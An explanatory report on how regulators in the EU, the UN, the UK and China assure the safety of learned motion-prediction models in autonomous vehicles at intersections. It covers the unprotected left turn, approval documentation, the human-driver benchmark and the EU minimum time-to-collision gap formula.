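# Safety assurance standards for learned motion prediction in autonomous vehicles at intersections

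## What motion prediction does at an intersection

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision. To cross an intersection, an ADS has to forecast where other road users will be a few seconds later, a task called motion prediction. Most current systems do this with a learned model, which is a program trained on recorded traffic instead of built from hand-written rules. Another part of the software, the planner, then uses the forecasts to choose the vehicle's path.

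Before an autonomous vehicle carries the public, someone has to show that it is safe enough, and countries differ on who must be convinced and when. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. A draft regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments in July takes this approach. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards, and the regulator acts afterwards if it finds a problem. Manufacturers often present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on a parallel set of draft UN rules, describes the safety case as the mechanism that organises everything else the manufacturer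 has to show. The "stated use" is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system. A maker can simplify the problem by narrowing the ODD, for instance by excluding junctions without a left-turn arrow.

Human drivers also do badly at intersections, which matters because the UN rules call for an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). In the United States, roughly a quarter of road deaths and half of road injuries happen at intersections each year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. Intersections and their approaches accounted for 30% of the vehicles in fatal crashes in 2023 and 55% of those in injury crashes, according to *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Vehicles turning left made up 13.9% of those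 in one- and two-vehicle injury crashes, against 3.4% for vehicles turning right, although NHTSA does not adjust for how often drivers make each turn. In the EU, junctions account for 18% of road deaths, and vulnerable road users (broadly, people on foot or on two wheels) are involved in 63% of those, according to the *European Commission Junctions Facts and Figures Report July 2024* (2024) from NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens.

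### One left turn, step by step

Where traffic drives on the right, a car turning left at a green light without a green arrow must give way to oncoming traffic. This is an unprotected left turn; where traffic drives on the left, the equivalent is a right turn. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sorts driving into 21 behaviours and gives this one the highest safety load. The car must keep a gap to oncoming traffic, avoid people on the crossings and stay stable through the curve, while also obeying the signal and the priority rules.

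Sensing comes before prediction. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors on the company's robotaxis in US cities. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser pulses, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. A detailed stored map supplies the lanes and junction layout in advance, which frees the onboard computer to process whatever is moving or new. Perception software combines all this into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a short history.

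The prediction model uses that list as input. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), a research predictor, takes in a map and the recent track of every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The map is divided into polygons that carry the lane shapes and the traffic rules attached to them. Each track contains the type of road user and its position, velocity, heading and size at each time step. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also includes traffic signals and fixed obstacles as possible inputs. It defines the task generally as estimating a probability distribution over future paths Y given the past states X and the surroundings I, or p(Y | X, I).

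A full distribution over paths is unwieldy, so most models return a short list of possible paths. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) describes the usual output as K future paths for a road user, each with a probability. For one oncoming car, six paths covering five seconds at ten steps a second contain 300 predicted positions and have six probabilities.

The planner uses predictions of how other road users will move to decide whether to start a turn. In an invented but typical case, the nearest oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where the two paths cross and is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its time to collision (TTC), the time it would take to reach that point at its present speed, is four seconds. The turning car, accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², needs 3.9 seconds to travel the roughly 15 metres required to get clear. The margin of 0.1 seconds is far too small. *From Operational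 Design Domain to Action* gives three conditions for starting the turn: the TTC of oncoming traffic must exceed a set value, the signal must permit the turn, and the crossing must be empty.

Time to collision (TTC) assumes that the other driver holds a steady speed, an assumption that a prediction model is meant to improve on. Suppose the model returns three paths for the oncoming car: continuing straight at the same speed (probability 0.70), slowing to turn right into the road the automated car plans to enter (0.25), and braking to let the automated car go (0.05). The planner compares candidate plans such as going now, creeping forward or waiting. One common method scores each plan by multiplying the harm it would lead to on each forecast path by that path's probability, then adding the results. Going now has a high expected harm because the oncoming car will probably continue straight,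 so the automated car waits. A second later the oncoming car slows with its indicator on, and the probabilities shift to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. A planner that considers only the most likely path would now prepare to follow the other car into the side road, while one that considers all three would still wait because going now carries a 15% chance of a serious collision.

The probabilities assigned to predicted paths matter as well as the paths themselves. *Mode-as-Sequence* does not require its confidence scores to add up to 1, arguing that their relative ranking is enough for planning. Ranking is enough for a planner that considers the few highest-ranked paths and keeps clear of them all, but a planner that multiplies harm by probability needs accurate probabilities.

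The cycle repeats several times a second for every road user in range. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on improving driving models and their training data together, includes an example of a left turn with several oncoming vehicles, the nearest a white SUV. After the SUV passes, the turning car should keep waiting, because the next car is close behind and would hit it if it turned between the two. A system can also be too cautious. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source system Autoware.Universe collided in seven of 273 test runs of unprotected left turns and was ultra-conservative in 245 of the other 266. Once a car has started to turn, stopping can be as dangerous as continuing, as in June 2022, when a robotaxi belonging to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise misjudged an oncoming car's path during a left turn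 in San Francisco and the two collided.

### How the model learns, and how it goes wrong

Chao, Haß and colleagues (2026), in *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections*, trained a small model on traffic at one Munich junction. Roadside sensors recorded about 90 minutes of traffic, from which the researchers extracted the tracks of some 22,600 road users. They cut the tracks into overlapping windows, each containing two seconds of past movement and the one to five seconds that followed. For every past time step, the model receives 30 numbers, which encode position, velocity, type of road user, nearest lane, distance from the lane's centre and the lane's direction. It does not receive the colour of the traffic light, so the signal can affect its predictions only through the way the road user is already moving.

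The recording already contains the correct future positions, so nobody has to label the data for training. The training program measures the squared distance between each position the model predicts and the recorded one. It then adjusts the model's 430,000 or so parameters slightly to reduce the average, and repeats this over several hundred thousand windows. One second ahead, a simple physical formula did slightly better than the plain learned model. From two seconds on, the learned model did better, because formulas that extend the present motion cannot follow the bend of a turn. However, the test tracks came from the same junction and recording as the training data, and Chao and colleagues name unfamiliar junction layouts as one of the main difficulties for learned models in general.

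Minimising squared error can produce a path that nobody drives. If half the drivers in a given position go straight on and half turn right, the single path with the lowest average squared error runs between the two, perhaps over the kerb. This is a large part of why models return several paths. Developers commonly train such models by correcting only the path that came closest to what happened, so the others can cover other manoeuvres.

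Ordinary programming faults occur in this work, and Chao and colleagues describe one. They wanted to penalise forecasts that strayed from the lanes. The model gives positions relative to where the road user was last seen, but the map uses fixed coordinates. If a programmer compares the two directly, the penalty comes out at about 1,050 metres whatever the model predicts, so it has practically no effect on training. The program runs without crashing or showing an error message, but the mistake is specific and can be located, and adding the missing offset fixes it.

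Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to an oncoming driver running the red light, because few drivers in the recording did so, and this driver runs it. The sensors worked, the code ran as intended, and every parameter has the value that training produced, so no engineer can point to one that is wrong. The forecast itself may not have been an error, since events with a 2% probability do happen. Only a large number of such forecasts can show whether the figure was too low.

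Safety engineering developed around hardware faults, such as a damaged processor or a loose connection, and one of its standard tests is to cause such a fault deliberately and observe the result. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test by falsifying the information that perception passes to the planning and control software. In simulation, automated vehicles crossed an unsignalised intersection 18,356 times, 9,661 of them with false information. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in position brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. These errors concerned the present rather than the future, but a bad forecast reaches the planner in much the same way, in the same format as a good one.

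Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a repair loop in which an automated critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as new training data, and the retrained system goes through simulation and a safety review before release. Retraining changes many parameters at once, so a fix for one junction can change behaviour at another. This is a good reason to retest far more than the case that failed.

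### Why intersections are hard

On a motorway, a forecast that everyone will stay in lane is right most of the time. At a junction, lanes branch and cross, and a car about to turn may look exactly like one going straight on until a second or two before the turn. The signals that might reveal the driver's intention are ambiguous. For example, an oncoming driver who flashes the headlights may be offering to give way or warning others to stay put. *DriveFoundry* advises ignoring the flash and judging the car's position and movement.

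Some road users are out of sight. A van waiting to turn the other way can hide a motorcycle behind it, and a model that forecasts from observed tracks predicts no path for a motorcycle that perception has not detected. The planner has to allow for the hidden motorcycle by some other means, such as creeping forward until the view is clear.

People also break traffic rules. By FHWA's count, 4,204 people died at US intersections with traffic signals in 2022, 1,272 of them in crashes that involved red-light running. Lane penalties like the one Chao and colleagues used make forecasts more lawful on average, but may make them less accurate for a driver who cuts the corner.

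The hardest part of prediction at an intersection is that other road users react to what the automated car does. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier work that treats the left turn as a game between two drivers. The turning driver can go or wait, and the oncoming driver can keep going or slow down. If neither yields, they may crash, and if both yield, both lose time, so each driver's best move depends on the other's. A model of p(Y | X, I) leaves out what the automated car is about to do, even though an oncoming driver who would hold speed past a stationary car may brake for one that edges forward.

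Some planners therefore use a separate forecast for each possible move. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests one that makes small probing movements to find out whether an oncoming driver will yield. In 20 simulated left turns through dense traffic, it had no collisions and one deadlock. One rival method got stuck in deadlocks, and another waited unnecessarily. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the risk of rare collisions, and the result applies to real traffic only to the extent that real drivers respond to probing as the simulated ones did.

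Surrounding traffic reacts to the tested system in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop test, such as a replayed recording. Waymo compares open-loop replay to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but do not react to you. The difference is large for a left turn, because the oncoming car in a replay arrives at its recorded moment even if the automated car has been inching into the oncoming car's lane for three seconds.

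### Separate modules, joint prediction and single networks

In the left turn above, a prediction model passed its forecasts to a separate planner. Much research still uses this design. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, reports that the best-known public datasets, including Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion, mainly supply tracks and maps that are ready for a model to use. Other models now forecast directly from camera images or lidar data. A separate prediction module is convenient for evaluators because they can score its forecasts against what the traffic then did.

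Commercial systems have been moving away from this arrangement. In Waymo's current design, one component combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower one interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and also generates the car's own path. A diagram in *ML at Waymo*, by the company's head of machine-learning platforms (Tsui, 2026), lists "driving actions" and "agent predictions" as outputs of that decoder. Engineers can still inspect the forecasts. But when one network produces both the forecast and the path, a correct forecast is weaker evidence that the car used it to choose its path.

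Tesla and Wayve, a British company, go further and present their systems as one network that handles the entire driving task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a newsletter article from late 2025, argues that the contrast with modular systems is overdrawn. A Waymo researcher explains in the article that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, by letting the correction for a bad driving decision pass back through every part of it. A system with several modules can learn this way, and Waymo's does. Wayve's own diagram includes a separate "safety expert sub-system".

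The designs do differ in how much can be inspected. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering may contain no explicit forecast of the oncoming car to compare with what that car did. Waymo gives this as a reason for not building one, and adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that risk a collision. Waymo is arguing for its own product, but the point about inspection holds regardless. The checking layer still needs prediction, because judging whether a path risks a collision requires some estimate of where other road users will be. In Waymo's 2025 description, the world decoder also produces signals for validating the path. If the check relies heavily on these signals, a bad forecast could cause errors in both the planner and the check. Waymo has not published how much the check relies on them.

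## How vehicle approval rules cover motion prediction

Approval rules mostly govern how a vehicle behaves on the road. They require it to give way, keep its distance and avoid collisions, but let the manufacturer choose the software. The rules therefore cover a learned prediction model indirectly, as a possible cause of bad driving and as part of a system the manufacturer must describe. How closely anyone examines the model depends on a few clauses about documents and hazard analysis.

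### What the EU requires of the vehicle

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets out the EU's detailed rules for fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking without a driver. An urban robotaxi falls under the first use.

The regulation divides the driving task into parts but does not list prediction as one of them. The list includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing a response, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed. Forecasting where an oncoming car will be in three seconds would belong between classifying the car and preparing a response. A table of example responses also omits prediction. It pairs an encroaching oncoming vehicle with slowing, stopping or moving aside, and a pedestrian on a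 crossing with yielding, slowing or stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, including some of the definitions. Its new definition of a tactical function covers perceiving the surroundings and planning, deciding and executing manoeuvres, but does not mention prediction.

Point 1.1.3 of Annex II in the European Commission's 2022 text comes closest to requiring prediction. It requires the system to "demonstrate anticipatory behaviour in interaction with other road user(s)". The stated aims are to control speed smoothly and to lower risk when a critical situation could be about to develop. The examples include visible or hidden pedestrians and cyclists, and vehicles that cross or cut in ahead.

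This duty still governs the car's behaviour. A car may satisfy it by slowing beside every parked van, without forecasting what people behind the van will do, but even an excellent forecast is not enough if the planner ignores it. Several other duties also depend on forecasts without mentioning them. The ADS must detect collision risks and brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and Annex III sets minimum gaps to priority traffic when the vehicle turns or crosses.

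The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria, the levels of risk that its evidence must show it has met. In choosing them, it must consider accident data, the performance of carefully driven manual vehicles and the state of the art. A footnote gives a suggested overall figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The manufacturer may use other measures if it can justify them.

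There is no matching figure for forecasts, and it would be hard to derive one. To turn one death in ten million hours into a tolerable rate of wrong forecasts, a regulator would need to know how often a wrong forecast makes the car move into danger, how often the other driver then brakes in time, and how often the remaining collisions kill someone. The planner affects the first rate as much as the prediction model does, so the same model could be acceptable in one car and dangerous in another.

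A different clause, which matters more at intersections, requires the manufacturer to show that risk is no higher than with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Without the scenario requirement, a robotaxi's very good record on straight roads could offset a poor one in left turns.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft regulation for focusing its tests on how the vehicle deals with other vehicles, which it considered inadequate for urban streets. The final text does require the ADS to avoid collisions with crossing pedestrians and cyclists within stated speeds. But people on foot or on two wheels are involved in most deaths at EU junctions, and their movements are less constrained by lanes, so evidence about forecasting cars is little help in assessing the more common kind of fatal crash.

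### What the authority inspects

The manufacturer prepares three sets of documents. The application briefly describes the system's functions, architecture, acceptance criteria and test results. The approval authority receives a fuller documentation package, bases its checks on it, and keeps it available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer retains confidential material and analysis data for the same period and must open them to inspection, for example at its engineering offices.

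The package that the manufacturer gives the authority must list every input to the ADS and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. It must also include a diagram of the main parts, including perception and a "characterisation of decision-making", and explain the signals that pass between them. For the software, the manufacturer outlines the architecture, identifies the design methods and tools, and gives evidence of how it arrived at the system's logic.

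These clauses suit hand-written software better than learned software. An engineer who has written a formula for accepting a gap can state exactly how the oncoming car's speed changes the decision. In a learned model like the small Munich one in the previous section, the effect of a car's speed depends on all the other inputs. Its makers could truthfully write that speed influences the predicted position, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from that. The regulation does not specify how much more detail they would need to give.

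The diagram raises a similar problem. For a modular system, it can show prediction as a box with labelled inputs and outputs, but if a single network handles the whole driving task, the software may have no separate prediction component. The regulation allows a manufacturer to draw several blocks for functions that one unit performs, if this makes the explanation clearer. An inspector would then need to find out whether the blocks correspond to anything that engineers can test separately.

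The hazard analysis requirement comes closest to mentioning prediction errors explicitly. The analysis must cover situations where the ADS creates unreasonable risk because it misunderstands its surroundings or fails to understand how other road users react. It must also cover the decisions the ADS makes when interacting with those road users, and foreseeable misuse or mistakes by people. These clauses clearly cover the case where an oncoming driver speeds up after the ADS predicts that the driver will yield.

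The regulation suggests established methods for the analysis. Failure mode and effects analysis traces the consequences of a failed part, while fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. System-theoretic process analysis fits a prediction model best because it identifies unsafe control actions, including those that occur when every part works as designed. For a left turn, the unsafe action might be starting to turn while an oncoming car is three seconds away. An analyst would then look for reasons the ADS might do this, such as a forecast that gives too much weight to the oncoming car's indicator. The team could then require the ADS to wait until the oncoming car has slowed, and test that requirement.

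The manufacturer keeps some material, including the hazard analysis, so an authority that reads only the package sent to its office may miss the pages most likely to discuss a wrong forecast. Manufacturers have a reasonable commercial motive for withholding these pages, which describe the product's weaknesses in detail, but inspectors have the right to see them. The authority must make spot checks and establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical, that the manufacturer has implemented it, and that the validation plans are robust and complete. Inspectors could follow one wrong forecast at a junction through the analysis, the fix and the retest, but they could also spend their time on other systems, such as backup brakes.

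The authority also arranges physical tests, including some that simulate a fault in an individual unit. The regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a plausible but wrong forecast does not fit that definition well. The regulation deals with such errors under "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations without any fault. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the life of the system, even after the authority has granted approval.

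Carmakers often buy driving software from other companies, so they may not have direct access to the training data and test records. The European Commission's 2026 amendment widened the clause on suppliers to cover any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system. The manufacturer must now make arrangements with all of them so that its safety management, meaning its processes for design, testing, fixing faults and release, meets the rules. An authority audits and certifies these processes separately from the vehicle.

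### The limit on robotaxi numbers

Fully automated vehicles have been able to enter the EU market since 2022 through a small-series scheme. The scheme exempts them from certain other vehicle rules but limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type in the EU each year. In the 2022 regulation, the Commission announced that it would prepare rules by July 2024 for unlimited production.

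An amendment in March 2026 lifted the limit for the first time, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission explained that suitable parking systems were ready for mass production and that new UN rules on steering and braking allowed them to pass ordinary vehicle approval. The 1,500 limit still applies to urban robotaxis, although a company can build up a larger fleet over several years because the limit applies to new registrations of each type. The limit is a condition of exemptions from other rules and isn't based on any finding about prediction, but it does restrict how quickly a company can deploy a flawed model across many vehicles.

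The new parking rules include a small intersection test. Another vehicle reaches a junction in the car park at about the same time as the automated one, which must respect the right of way. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. At parking speeds a car can stop within a few metres, so a poor prediction has much less time to cause harm than it would in a left turn across city traffic.

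### The two UN regulations

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two closely related sets of rules on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among their supporters. There are two sets because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement among countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country in the 1998 agreement decides how much of GTR 26 to write into its own law, and Sidley points out that the regulation changes nothing automatically in the United States.

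Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The treaty notice sets this legal timetable, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The regulation will not bind a country when it takes effect if that country objects or gives notice that it will not apply it from the start. Officials are already preparing for it to pass, and a workshop on putting both sets of rules into practice first met in October.

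Both texts put less weight on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a GlobalAutoRegs page that collects official meeting reports, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. The manufacturer supports the safety case with evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, then reports how the vehicles perform in service.

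The draft GTR's requirements on driving are short and general. Sidley quotes it as providing that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The ADS also has to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving, and reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The GTR sets no numerical performance requirements, so a manufacturer has to define a safe gap for an unprotected left turn and defend its choice, whereas the EU regulation gives a formula.

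Delegates also discussed a proposal from Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, to add animals to the definition of "other road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, for instance in an annex table. The definition could matter for prediction, because duties towards "other road users" may require the ADS to anticipate their movements as well as detect them.

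Blocking traffic can also breach the draft rules, which prohibit unreasonable disruption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal from April to clarify this prohibition. Normal driving sometimes makes others adjust their speed, and the proposed guidance lists waiting at an unprotected turn as an example that does not break the rule. This protects a cautious car that waits for a proper gap, but it is less clear how the rule would apply to a system like the open-source one in the previous section, which was ultra-conservative in most of its left-turn runs. An authority would have to judge whether that much waiting still counts as normal driving.

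In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper that, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation 185 without specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions without corresponding requirements. The UK asked whether to align the assessment chapter with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. If a requirement on interacting with other road users has no stated assessment, two authorities can reasonably demand very different evidence for it.

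At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that accept another country's approval. The UK answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Under mutual recognition, one authority's inspectors may therefore be the only people outside the company to examine a prediction model that is later used in many countries.

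### The competent and careful human driver

The central principle of the UN rules is that an ADS must not create unreasonable risk and must drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). This is a stricter standard than the average driver. Crash statistics include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system could beat the average while driving worse than an attentive person.

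The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would present in a comparable service, which suggests a comparison with the average driver. But it also tells manufacturers to consider data on competently and carefully driven vehicles when they set their acceptance criteria.

The human standard is difficult to apply to one left turn because careful drivers accept different gaps, and what seems careful in one city would hold up traffic in another. Drafters have argued over how much of this the guidance should settle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal in May that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, allowing for national differences. The later wording summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes the careful driver as a general concept, lets manufacturers combine methods,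 and does not treat any method as better by default. It names two broad types of method, based on either a reference driver or behaviour.

An evaluator using a reference-driver method might put a mathematical model of an attentive driver, with a set reaction time and braking strength, into the same situation as the ADS and check whether the model avoids the crash. An evaluator using a behaviour-based method might list what a careful driver does at a left turn, such as creeping forward when a van blocks the view, and check whether the ADS does the same.

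The reference driver test and a behaviour-based evaluation can give opposite results for the same crash. Suppose an oncoming car runs a red light and hits the ADS vehicle as it turns. If the reference driver begins to react only when the other car enters the junction, it may crash too, in which case the ADS passes. A behaviour-based evaluator might notice that the oncoming car was still travelling at full speed 40 metres before the red light, and fail the ADS because a careful driver would have waited. The results differ because the first method does not consider whether the ADS predicted early that the other driver was unlikely to stop.

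Letting manufacturers choose their method therefore gives them some control over how demanding the standard is. The argument for allowing this is that there is no agreed model of a careful driver for every manoeuvre in every country, and a poor official model could lock in the wrong behaviour. The proposed wording does require data on human drivers to be properly selected and interpreted, which gives an authority grounds to reject a comparison group picked to make the system look good.

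The guidance explains the requirements and gives examples but adds no legal obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a version to WP.29 for its November 2026 session. Formal adoption could follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### Retraining and AI law

Manufacturers usually improve a prediction model by retraining it. A UN forum document on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version. The manufacturer must verify, validate and assess it again, then release it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs vehicle software updates. According to the document, regulated safety systems do not continue training while in use, so a car's prediction model stays the same until the next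 update.

This makes sense for approval, because an authority cannot usefully assess a model that keeps changing. The EU regulation is more open. It requires manufacturers that use continuous learning algorithms to document their data processing, and does not prohibit such algorithms in that clause. It also requires a new software identification when a change alters a unit's function for the purposes of the regulation. A retrained prediction model still performs the same function, but it may give a cyclist a different probability of crossing, and it is debatable whether that counts as an altered function.

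How much an authority should recheck after a system update is also unsettled. The UN drafting group lists system updates and their thresholds as future work. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", which GlobalAutoRegs describes as an addition to a company's existing safety, cybersecurity and update processes. It would cover data, model development, validation, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update.

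Under the Dutch proposal, a company can retest every new version of a model without asking an authority to approve it again. This would make frequent improvements practical, including fixes for dangerous forecasts, but it moves trust from the product to the company's procedures. A company can follow a good procedure and still release a worse model, especially if its test set contains few examples of the junction where the model's forecasts have changed.

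The UN texts do not set separate performance requirements for learned software, but the draft GTR contains a statement on the use of AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), two trade bodies, CLEPA for parts suppliers and OICA for vehicle makers, have proposed a clarification of that statement.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, leaves vehicles largely to the type-approval system. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and robustness, but it exempts products covered by the EU's main vehicle regulations, listed in a section of Annex I, from most of its direct obligations. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. This duty applies to rules made under the same article of EU vehicle law that the Commission used to issue Regulation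 2022/1426. A manufacturer therefore does not have to show that its prediction model meets the AI Act's data-quality rules unless the Commission puts similar rules into vehicle law. The March 2026 amendment on parking does not mention the Act in its recitals.

### British and Chinese rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same human comparison as the UN rules. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Like the UN rules, the Act concerns the result on the road, and it leaves how to judge that result to the principles and later regulations. This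 helps explain why British officials have been so active in drafting the UN guidance on the same standard.

China is developing a national regulation from the draft GTR. Its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the Chinese text included additional and more detailed provisions to fit the country's regulatory system, according to the GlobalAutoRegs meeting report. A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse much of its safety case in China, but evidence accepted under the broader UN wording may not be enough there.

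### Should the rules name the technology?

One argument for leaving prediction out of the rules is that designs change quickly. A few years ago, a regulator could have required every ADS to contain a separate prediction module that reached a certain accuracy on recorded traffic. Waymo now produces forecasts and driving paths in the same component, and other companies describe their whole system as one network. Such a rule would have obstructed both designs without any evidence that they were less safe. It might also have encouraged companies to improve their scores on recorded traffic instead of their driving.

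Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue that laws on automated vehicles should support new technology and avoid overregulation, while giving companies enough legal certainty. Technology-neutral rules are better at supporting new technology than at providing certainty, because they let a developer use any kind of model but don't specify how much evidence about that model an authority will want.

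The objection is that good behaviour in a test reveals little about rare situations when nobody can examine how the system reached its decisions. Japan raised this problem with the UN group in October 2026, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper covered end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan recognised their benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It also noted that their decisions are hard to examine, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find.

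Two robotaxis could each turn left in front of a motorcycle and collide with it for different reasons. One might fail to detect the motorcycle, while the other detects it but predicts that it will slow down. The collisions would look the same from outside, but the first robotaxi's developer would need to improve its sensing and the second's its prediction. If neither the developer nor the investigator can tell which error occurred, they cannot be confident that the next software version has fixed it.

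The objection is strong, but it does not require a return to rules about particular modules. A regulator could require enough recorded information to reconstruct why the vehicle moved, including evidence about the learned part, and let each company decide how its software provides it. A modular system could record its forecasts. A single network might need an extra output, and its maker would have to show that this output reflects what actually influenced the driving.

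Japan has proposed identifying the issues that end-to-end systems raise, discussing whether they need specific requirements, and then considering amendments. The next UN drafting group was scheduled to first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with draft proposals due by January 2029. Its mandate requires any proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. In the meantime, an authority that wants evidence about a prediction model has to request it under the general clauses on hazard analysis and the safety case.

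## Rules for safe gaps and assumptions about other drivers

Whether a gap is safe depends on what the other driver does next. A fifty-metre gap may be plenty if an oncoming driver brakes but far too short if the driver speeds up. EU law, an engineering standard and two mathematical methods state their assumptions about other drivers explicitly, so an outsider can check them. In a learned prediction model, the equivalent assumptions are spread across its parameters.

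### The EU gap formula

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers three manoeuvres in Annex III, Part 1, point 1.3: merging with traffic on the road the vehicle is joining, turning across oncoming traffic, and crossing a road whose traffic has priority. An unprotected left turn usually involves both turning across and merging. Ideally, priority traffic in the lane the vehicle is joining should not have to slow down. Where that is not possible, its time to collision (TTC) must stay above a minimum. This minimum is based on a priority driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

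For turning across and crossing, the minimum is the time that corresponds to the priority car's stopping distance. A car at speed v travels 1.5v metres while its driver reacts and v²/(2×3) metres while braking to a stop. Dividing the total by v gives:

minimum TTC = v/(2×3) + 1.5 seconds, with v in metres per second.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the minimum is about 3.8 seconds, or 53 metres. At 25 mph, it is about 3.4 seconds, or 38 metres. Merging needs less room because the driver behind only has to slow to the automated car's speed. The same reasoning gives the threshold for merging, with the difference between the two speeds in place of v.

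The figures apply only to dry roads in good condition where no more specific traffic rule exists. If a slippery surface limited braking to 2 m/s², the same calculation at 50 km/h would give 5.0 seconds, or 69 metres. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* also recommends a much larger gap in poor visibility.

A manufacturer may use different values if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports the assumptions with monitoring data from vehicles in service. A company launching its first robotaxi has little such data, so this option is more useful for later versions. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 replaced the diagram of the three manoeuvres but did not change the thresholds.

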